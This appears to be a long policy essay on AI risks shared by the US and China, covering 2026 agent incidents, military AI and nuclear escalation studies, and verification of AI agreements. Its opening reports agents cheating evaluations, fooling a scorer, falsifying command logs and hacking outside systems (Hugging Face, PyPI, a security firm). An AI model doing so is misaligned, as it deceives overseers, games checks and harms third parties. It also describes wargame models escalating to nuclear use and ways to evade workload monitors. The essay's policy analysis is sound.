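The largest incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reconstructs what happened next.

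OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But the agents shared a system for installing software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for others there. Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not work. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat.

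Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Others hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July the agents gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although many recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

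The attack was pointless even for the agents' own goal, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get around. The flags the agents already had would apparently have passed.

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples were small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not a human overseer. That is somewhat reassuring, but people also rely on those records to find out what an agent did.

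Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published account. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how their training had produced this behaviour, the two questions that matter most for Sullivan's fear of catastrophe.

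Anthropic's incidents were smaller. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026. In all four, an outside firm had built the exercise and the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

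In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation.

At first Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. When Anthropic recreated the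 situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after writing that the setting was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is wary of drawing strong conclusions from their 30% figure.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise. These findings do not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

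By Sullivan's own definition, misalignment is already happening rather than further ahead. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in the month most newspapers printed his essay. The events at OpenAI also undercut the comforting assumption that a misaligned system would have to act alone. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

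The evidence for grievous harm to humanity is weaker. Neither investigation showed a model seeking power for its own sake or trying to hurt people. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, and the Claude models were trying to finish an exercise. All of them were doing hacking tests, which require breaking into systems, and the Claude models were running without the safeguards used in the public versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

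Sullivan was right to put the catastrophe in the future, but his phrasing made the underlying problem sound more distant than it was. An agent with a narrow goal, good hacking skills and a habit of explaining away the signs that it should stop can do serious damage even without grand ambitions. The same behaviour could be much worse in a more capable model, or in one connected to something more important than a software library. Anthropic gives this as one reason it supports slowing frontier development.

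### Which dangers threaten both countries alike?

A contagious engineered pathogen is the most evenly shared danger, since it would spread through both populations whoever released it. Misalignment is shared almost as evenly, because an agent that breaks out of a test attacks whatever it can reach. The strangers who installed the Mythos 5 package, for example, could have been anywhere. Neither government gains from such an accident, but each might be tempted to hide its own, and the incident channel of September 2026 is meant to address that problem.

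*From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast episode, lists AI-enabled cyber and biological risks among the concerns the US and China share. R. David Edelman, who appears in it, spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and national security. On the evidence so far, the episode seems right about biological risks and cybercrime but not about cyber espionage. Criminals rob companies in both countries, so each government has a reason to help catch them. But Washington and Beijing also use hacking to spy on each other, and neither is likely to stop.

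A market crash would hurt both economies, though probably not equally, because China keeps its financial system partly closed to foreign money. A new bilateral channel is least necessary for this danger, because the United States and China already belong to the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers and regulators can discuss AI trading agents without waiting for a summit.

A group's attack drones threaten whichever country it regards as its enemy. The Yemeni cell was also working on a missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, which could reach American forces in the region but not China.

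Disinformation is the least promising subject for joint work, even though both governments would readily sign a statement condemning it. Anthropic caught a contractor in China, probably working for government clients, using Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into official briefings that treated dissidents and foreign media as threats to political stability. If an American negotiator proposed joint action against campaigns that "destabilise governments", the Chinese side might name newspapers and human rights groups as targets.

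## Could military AI start or widen a war by accident?

Sullivan warns that AI-powered military systems could cause an unintended conflict or catastrophic escalation, because AI shortens "decision loops" (the time between noticing something and acting on it) and changes how each side deters the other. Nobody has publicly documented a war that an AI system started. The evidence for this risk comes from experiments, older accidents with simpler machines, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, in which the US military used AI to help pick targets on a large scale.

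### Where AI enters a military decision

Suppose a command centre detects an unknown object heading towards its forces. AI can play a part in every step that follows:

1. Sensing: satellites, radars and drones collect more data than people could ever look at, so software selects what seems worth attention. Officers never see what it discards.
2. Classification: the software labels the object, for example as a missile or an airliner. It can go wrong if the object looks unlike anything in its training data, if its records are out of date, or if an enemy is trying to fool it.
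3. Advice: a decision-support system ranks the threats and suggests responses. A sensible option that it leaves out may never come up.
4. Human approval: an officer accepts or rejects the suggestion, sometimes within seconds and with little to go on except what the software displays.
5. Action: the weapon fires. The other side sees an attack and cannot see the mistake behind it, and its own sensors and software begin the same process.

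Rushing is most dangerous at the approval step, which is the last chance to catch an earlier error. If both sides have shortened the whole process, they could strike each other several times over one mistake before a political leader on either side hears of it.

The 2024 promise by Biden and Xi covers only human approval, and only for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some version of this promise, all except Israel and North Korea.

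### Why a person may still depend on the machine

Suppose a warning system catches every real attack and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. If one event in a million is an attack, then out of a million events the system flags the one attack and about 1,000 harmless events. So only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks and *f* is the share of harmless events that the system wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Changing either number makes a large difference:

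| Events that are attacks | Harmless events wrongly flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

These numbers are invented because governments keep the real ones secret. In the middle row, the system is a thousand times less likely to raise an alarm over a harmless event, yet an alarm still has no better than an even chance of being real. The bottom row shows the original system in a severe crisis, when attacks are much more likely. An officer should take the alarm more seriously then, but somebody has to judge how likely an attack is. If an AI system also makes that judgement and overestimates the risk, the officer will trust the alarm far too much.

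The officer cannot see the missile directly, so they need information from another source to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar did not confirm the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single confidence score could have hidden the disagreement that helped Petrov.

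People also tend to rely on automated systems more than the systems' accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias. They may act on a system's bad advice, or fail to act because it raised no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

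The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task three years earlier.

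Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include trials where the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in roughly 45% of trials, which made this the more common error. It suggests distrust of the AI, although some people may simply have been confident in their own answer.

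This is moderately good news for the US Army. But the subjects were cadets rather than experienced commanders, nobody's life depended on their answers, and in the trials that counted they could check the aircraft's shape. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues mention an earlier review which found that consistently accurate automation produces more automation bias than automation of varying quality. That makes the system in the middle row of the table worrying. It would raise false alarms so rarely that its operators would learn to trust it, yet half of its alarms would be false.

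### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are most likely to enter military decisions as advisers. The Pentagon was testing five of them for military planning in 2023. Since then, researchers have tested how aggressive models are by putting them in charge of imaginary countries or asking them what a real country should do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment. Copies of one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five escalated, often suddenly, even when the scenario began peacefully. In that peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took, while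 GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions and once gave as its reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that allowed a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

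Payne also built accidents into the game. The program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. In two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had made an extreme choice short of that, and an accident escalated it. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, because the other side might now think them reckless. Military hotlines are meant to clear up such confusion, but they only help if the caller is honest and the other side believes the caller.

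The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A human player who wanted to win might well have used nuclear weapons too. Payne had no human players to compare the models with, and 21 games are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one model.

Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for advice on single decisions, with no game to win. Eight models answered every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers on several areas of nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. ERNIE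 and GLM are both Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how often it recommends nuclear threats or use.

The inconsistency is more worrying than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines.

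Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not request more information or propose a private message to the other side. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has developed military decision systems for the US government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which only the language of the question changed. Some of the models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

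None of this shows whether people would do better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison between people and AI models in *Human vs. Machine*, using a scenario close to the one Sullivan fears. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis, running 80 games for each set-up.

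Teams of experts that had acted aggressively before the accident had a 94% chance of doing so again afterwards. Teams that had first tried to calm the situation still had a 65% chance of then acting aggressively, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The experts also recommended much the same rules for using the AI weapon whether the organisers had described it as accurate or inaccurate, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies on human judgement as the safeguard.

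Unlike the experts, the models' simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they recommended. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Lamparth and colleagues did not test any model from 2025 or 2026, and the newer studies have no human players, so nobody knows how today's models compare with experts.

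### What the American and Chinese militaries use

The best-known American system is Maven. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 with Google as a partner, but Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over, as Democracy Now! reported. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, an American army corps using it needed just 20 people to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified the top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons.

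A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it covers weapons, not systems like Maven that provide advice to the people using them. The United States also led a political declaration on military AI, whose recommendations to governments include training their personnel to guard against automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China had not.

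Much less is public about China. It wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Kahn and colleagues report that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with AI decision support in its command structure. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a freely available American model, for intelligence work and operational advice. But a research project is weak evidence of what Chinese units have in service, and outsiders know little about how thoroughly a Chinese officer must check a machine's advice before acting on it.

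Even less is known about nuclear systems. Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command and control among the areas where armed forces are developing or fielding AI, but give no details for either country. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which ought to reduce the pressure to act on an uncertain alarm. However, the Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an incoming strike, before any warhead lands, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Some governments may even see an advantage in reducing human control. Payne cites 2025 survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable because a person has less chance to back down.

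### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while other counts exceed 170. Most of the dead were children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

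People had several chances to catch the error. The Decoder reported that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting software contained alerts.

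AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and press reports citing US officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that such a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

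These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If a reviewer approved an old record because the software presented it, the strike was both a human error and a case of automation bias. To determine whether that happened, the public would need to know what Maven displayed, which alerts the reviewers saw and how long they spent on the target. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

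Speed probably mattered, whoever was to blame. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If one target record in 1,000 is badly out of date, a list that long will contain about one on average. Planners of a slower campaign would have the same faulty records but more time to find the errors.

The strike came after a war had already begun that day, but the same mistake during a standoff between American and Chinese forces, before anyone had fired, could start one.

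### How AI could prevent mistakes

Sullivan's essay doesn't mention that military AI could also make an accidental war less likely. People make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

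The Minab case also supports this argument. Satellite pictures taken over the years showed the school's new walls and separate entrance. Software is well suited to comparing old and new pictures of thousands of sites, which is tedious for people. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work well as long as the checking software does not rely on the same outdated records as the software that picks the targets.

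Speed can also help prevent an accidental war. If AI cuts the analysis of a suspected attack from ten minutes to two, a leader gains eight minutes to seek confirmation or call the other side. But a military can instead use those minutes to strike sooner or strike more targets. In Iran, the US military used much of the time it saved to attack thousands of targets in a short period.

Washington and Beijing could therefore reduce the danger without giving up military AI. Each could require a second, independent source before acting on a machine's warning, and could set aside some of the time AI saves for human checks. Both would follow such rules out of self-interest, since neither wants a war over a software error. But each would also worry that the other might drop the checks in a crisis to gain a few minutes, and neither could use satellites to verify how long the other's officers deliberate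 before acting.

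## Could an AI agreement be checked as nuclear treaties are?

A government will hesitate to give anything up if it cannot check on its rival, so the comparison with arms control depends on verification. Nuclear inspectors count the weapons that some countries are allowed to keep, and they track material that other countries could turn into weapons.

### How nuclear verification works

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and relied on satellites to check compliance. A missile silo takes months to build and is easy to photograph from above. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

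Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so later treaties added inspections. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with an identifying number for each. Each side could then carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers to protect the design. A small sample was enough because the hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would pick.

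The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works more like an auditor. A nuclear plant reports its stock of uranium or plutonium at the start and end of a period, along with everything that came in and went out. The inspectors then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements are never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether 80 kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the agency therefore backs up the accounts with inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and samples that reveal traces of undeclared material.

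The system has had failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until after the 1991 Gulf War. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a detailed study of how governments could check AI rules, says the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

Governments also have to agree on how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, where they could also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

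The precedent is also weak for Sullivan's purposes because it is mostly American and Soviet, and New START expired in February 2026 after years without inspections. China has never joined a treaty that limits the number of its nuclear weapons, so Washington and Beijing have no similar history of inspections to build on.

### Counting algorithms or counting chips

Sullivan is right that algorithms are harder to count than missiles. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. The file gives off no radiation, and anyone who has it can copy it. Testers learn what a model can do by giving it tasks, so they may miss an important ability if they don't think to test for it.

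The main reply is that inspectors could count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. The chips are also hard to make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Baker and colleagues also considered tracking electricity or algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little physical space.

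An agreement could then limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed such a limit as part of an agreement led by the United States and China.

Baker and colleagues set out a framework in which inspectors would have to check that developers describe their work truthfully, that the work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. They note that a cheat will target the weakest check.

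### How many chips would a banned training run need?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^27 operations, which is the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 manages during a long run. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so a run at the limit needs:

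10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000 chips

A site with 290,000 chips is hard to hide because, at about one kilowatt per chip, it draws 290 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station.

But training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in the same 100 days with about 96,000 chips. That run would use only a third of the operations, so it would be legal under the original limit. To cover the same models, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

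Some proposals start with much lower limits:

| Limit on training operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed if methods are three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 96,000 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 960 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 96 |

Scher and colleagues chose the lowest of these limits. Nobody could reliably find 290 hidden chips from space, so their plan depends on moving chips into monitored buildings before anyone can hide them.

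A developer breaking the agreement could also train for 300 days instead of 100, which would cut the number of chips needed from 96,000 to 32,000. It could spread the chips over ten sites too, although training across distant sites is harder. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular AI capability forever. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

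### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were at their registered locations. This would expose large diversions from declared sites, but not chips that were never registered.

The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In the example above, a million chips would be enough for three of the larger runs or ten of the more efficient ones.

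A registry of new chips is more practical because there are few factories to watch, and building a secret one for frontier chips is not feasible today. Chips could also help prove their own location by responding to a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Delaying the response would only make the chip seem farther away. But an operator who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as novel and not invasive. It also suggests that using such checks to enforce export controls would be a trial run for checking AI agreements.

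Satellites could find some of the sites missing from the registry. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten say they based their 10,000-chip threshold on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

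Electricity records can support the satellite images, but only if the power companies cooperate. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A cheat could hide the chips inside one of these or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a cheat took such steps, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 96,000-chip run falls just inside that range, though a site that large would still be difficult to conceal.

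### Finding out what the chips are doing

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now. Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and check for tampering. But a row of chips looks much the same whatever it is calculating, and an operator can stop a forbidden job before the inspectors arrive. Inspections also take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

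Some modern chips have a feature called secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved software. That software could sign a tamper-resistant record of each job the chip runs. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. In principle, chips with these features offer the clearest view of what a data centre is doing.

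These features have a poor security record, though. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component with a high official rating. The owner of a data centre has unlimited time alone with its chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily trust chips the other had designed. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

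Separate devices avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing chips. A network tap copies a sample of the data that passes between chips, so inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared. The tap is useless if the operator encrypts the data and withholds the key. The most thorough taps would also need redesigned hardware.

A simpler method uses a power sensor, since training and running a model draw current in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell them apart. The monitor learned only from permitted activity (idle time and the running of finished models) and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden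 training with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, monitors on 290,000 chips would raise about 33,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or accept a less sensitive monitor. Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the system by secretly training a model while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like, because the monitor can then treat later training as normal. Inspectors would need to supervise that first recording closely.

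Inspectors can also re-run part of the training. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model as it trains, along with the code and data that produced each stage. The inspectors pick stages at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trust and compare the results. If a fraction *q* of the stages is false and the inspectors check *k* stages, their chance of catching at least one false stage is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Checking 60 stages gives a 95% chance if 5% of the stages are false, but only a 45% chance if 1% are.

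An honest re-run may not match exactly because of small differences between chips, so inspectors have to accept near matches, and a cheat can try to fake a stage that comes close enough. Inspectors also need secure computers that can handle the developer's code without leaking it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines re-running with network taps on one rack of chips. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds these tools, has a reason to be optimistic. Another company, Lucid Computing, has let a government-funded team of attackers control the tests of its system, and the team publishes both the failures and the successes.

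Cryptography may eventually make some re-running unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. But such a proof cannot show that the data centre did nothing else.

Re-running has the same gap, because a developer could submit one training run for checking while secretly doing another. Inspectors have to account for all the computing work, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. They estimate how much work all the chips could have done, subtract the work they have checked, and ask about the rest. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit short of a shutdown needs audited accounts like these, because a developer could otherwise cheat by using unmonitored chips.

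The accounts would have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that company logs alone are too easy to manipulate but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They want companies to cut the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable, for example from 66% to 20%, and a 6% error would not hide a failure to do that. But it could hide a single forbidden run. In a country with five million chips, 6% is 300,000, slightly more than the 290,000 in the example.

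### Whistleblowers

People who work on AI can reveal what instruments miss. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Neither list is likely to include everyone who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors. This would need little new technology, so governments could set it up sooner than most of the technical checks.

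Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95% for a team of 300 but only 18% for a team of 20. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Someone who tells foreign inspectors about a secret state project may also risk prison, unless the agreement offers protection that both governments honour. AI could weaken this method by reducing the number of people a project needs.

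### How soon could inspectors use these methods?

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but concluded that cheats could probably get around the chip-based methods until researchers had done much more development and testing. The field has grown since then, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the methods still varied in maturity. Their group includes both Chinese and Western researchers, which is encouraging because Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that only Americans have designed.

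For now, the strictest agreement, a shutdown of data centres, would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without knowing anything about the software inside. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, though better verification tools would let them reopen.

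A middle option would let chips run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this easier to check than a limit on the size of training runs, but warns against neglecting the harder problem of checking such a limit. Both governments want their companies to keep training models, so a method that works only if all training stops would be of limited use to them.

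### Why a finished model is different

Counting chips limits who can train a frontier model but does very little to control who has one afterwards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under 15 minutes. Many large models can run on a single server with eight chips. Stolen uranium, by contrast, can't be copied, and its owner can measure the loss.

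This makes the weights worth stealing. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to learn what it could do, because the company had not made it available for testing. A treaty inspector counting chips would probably not notice such a theft.

Altering a model also takes little computing power. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, which 29 of the chips in the example could perform in 100 days. Baker and colleagues' system would not cover most small-scale use of finished models. Yet terrorists, the first danger on Sullivan's list, would be much more likely to steal or download a model than to train one. Good security at the company that holds the weights is therefore more useful against them than a registry of chips.

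### Why dual use is harder for AI

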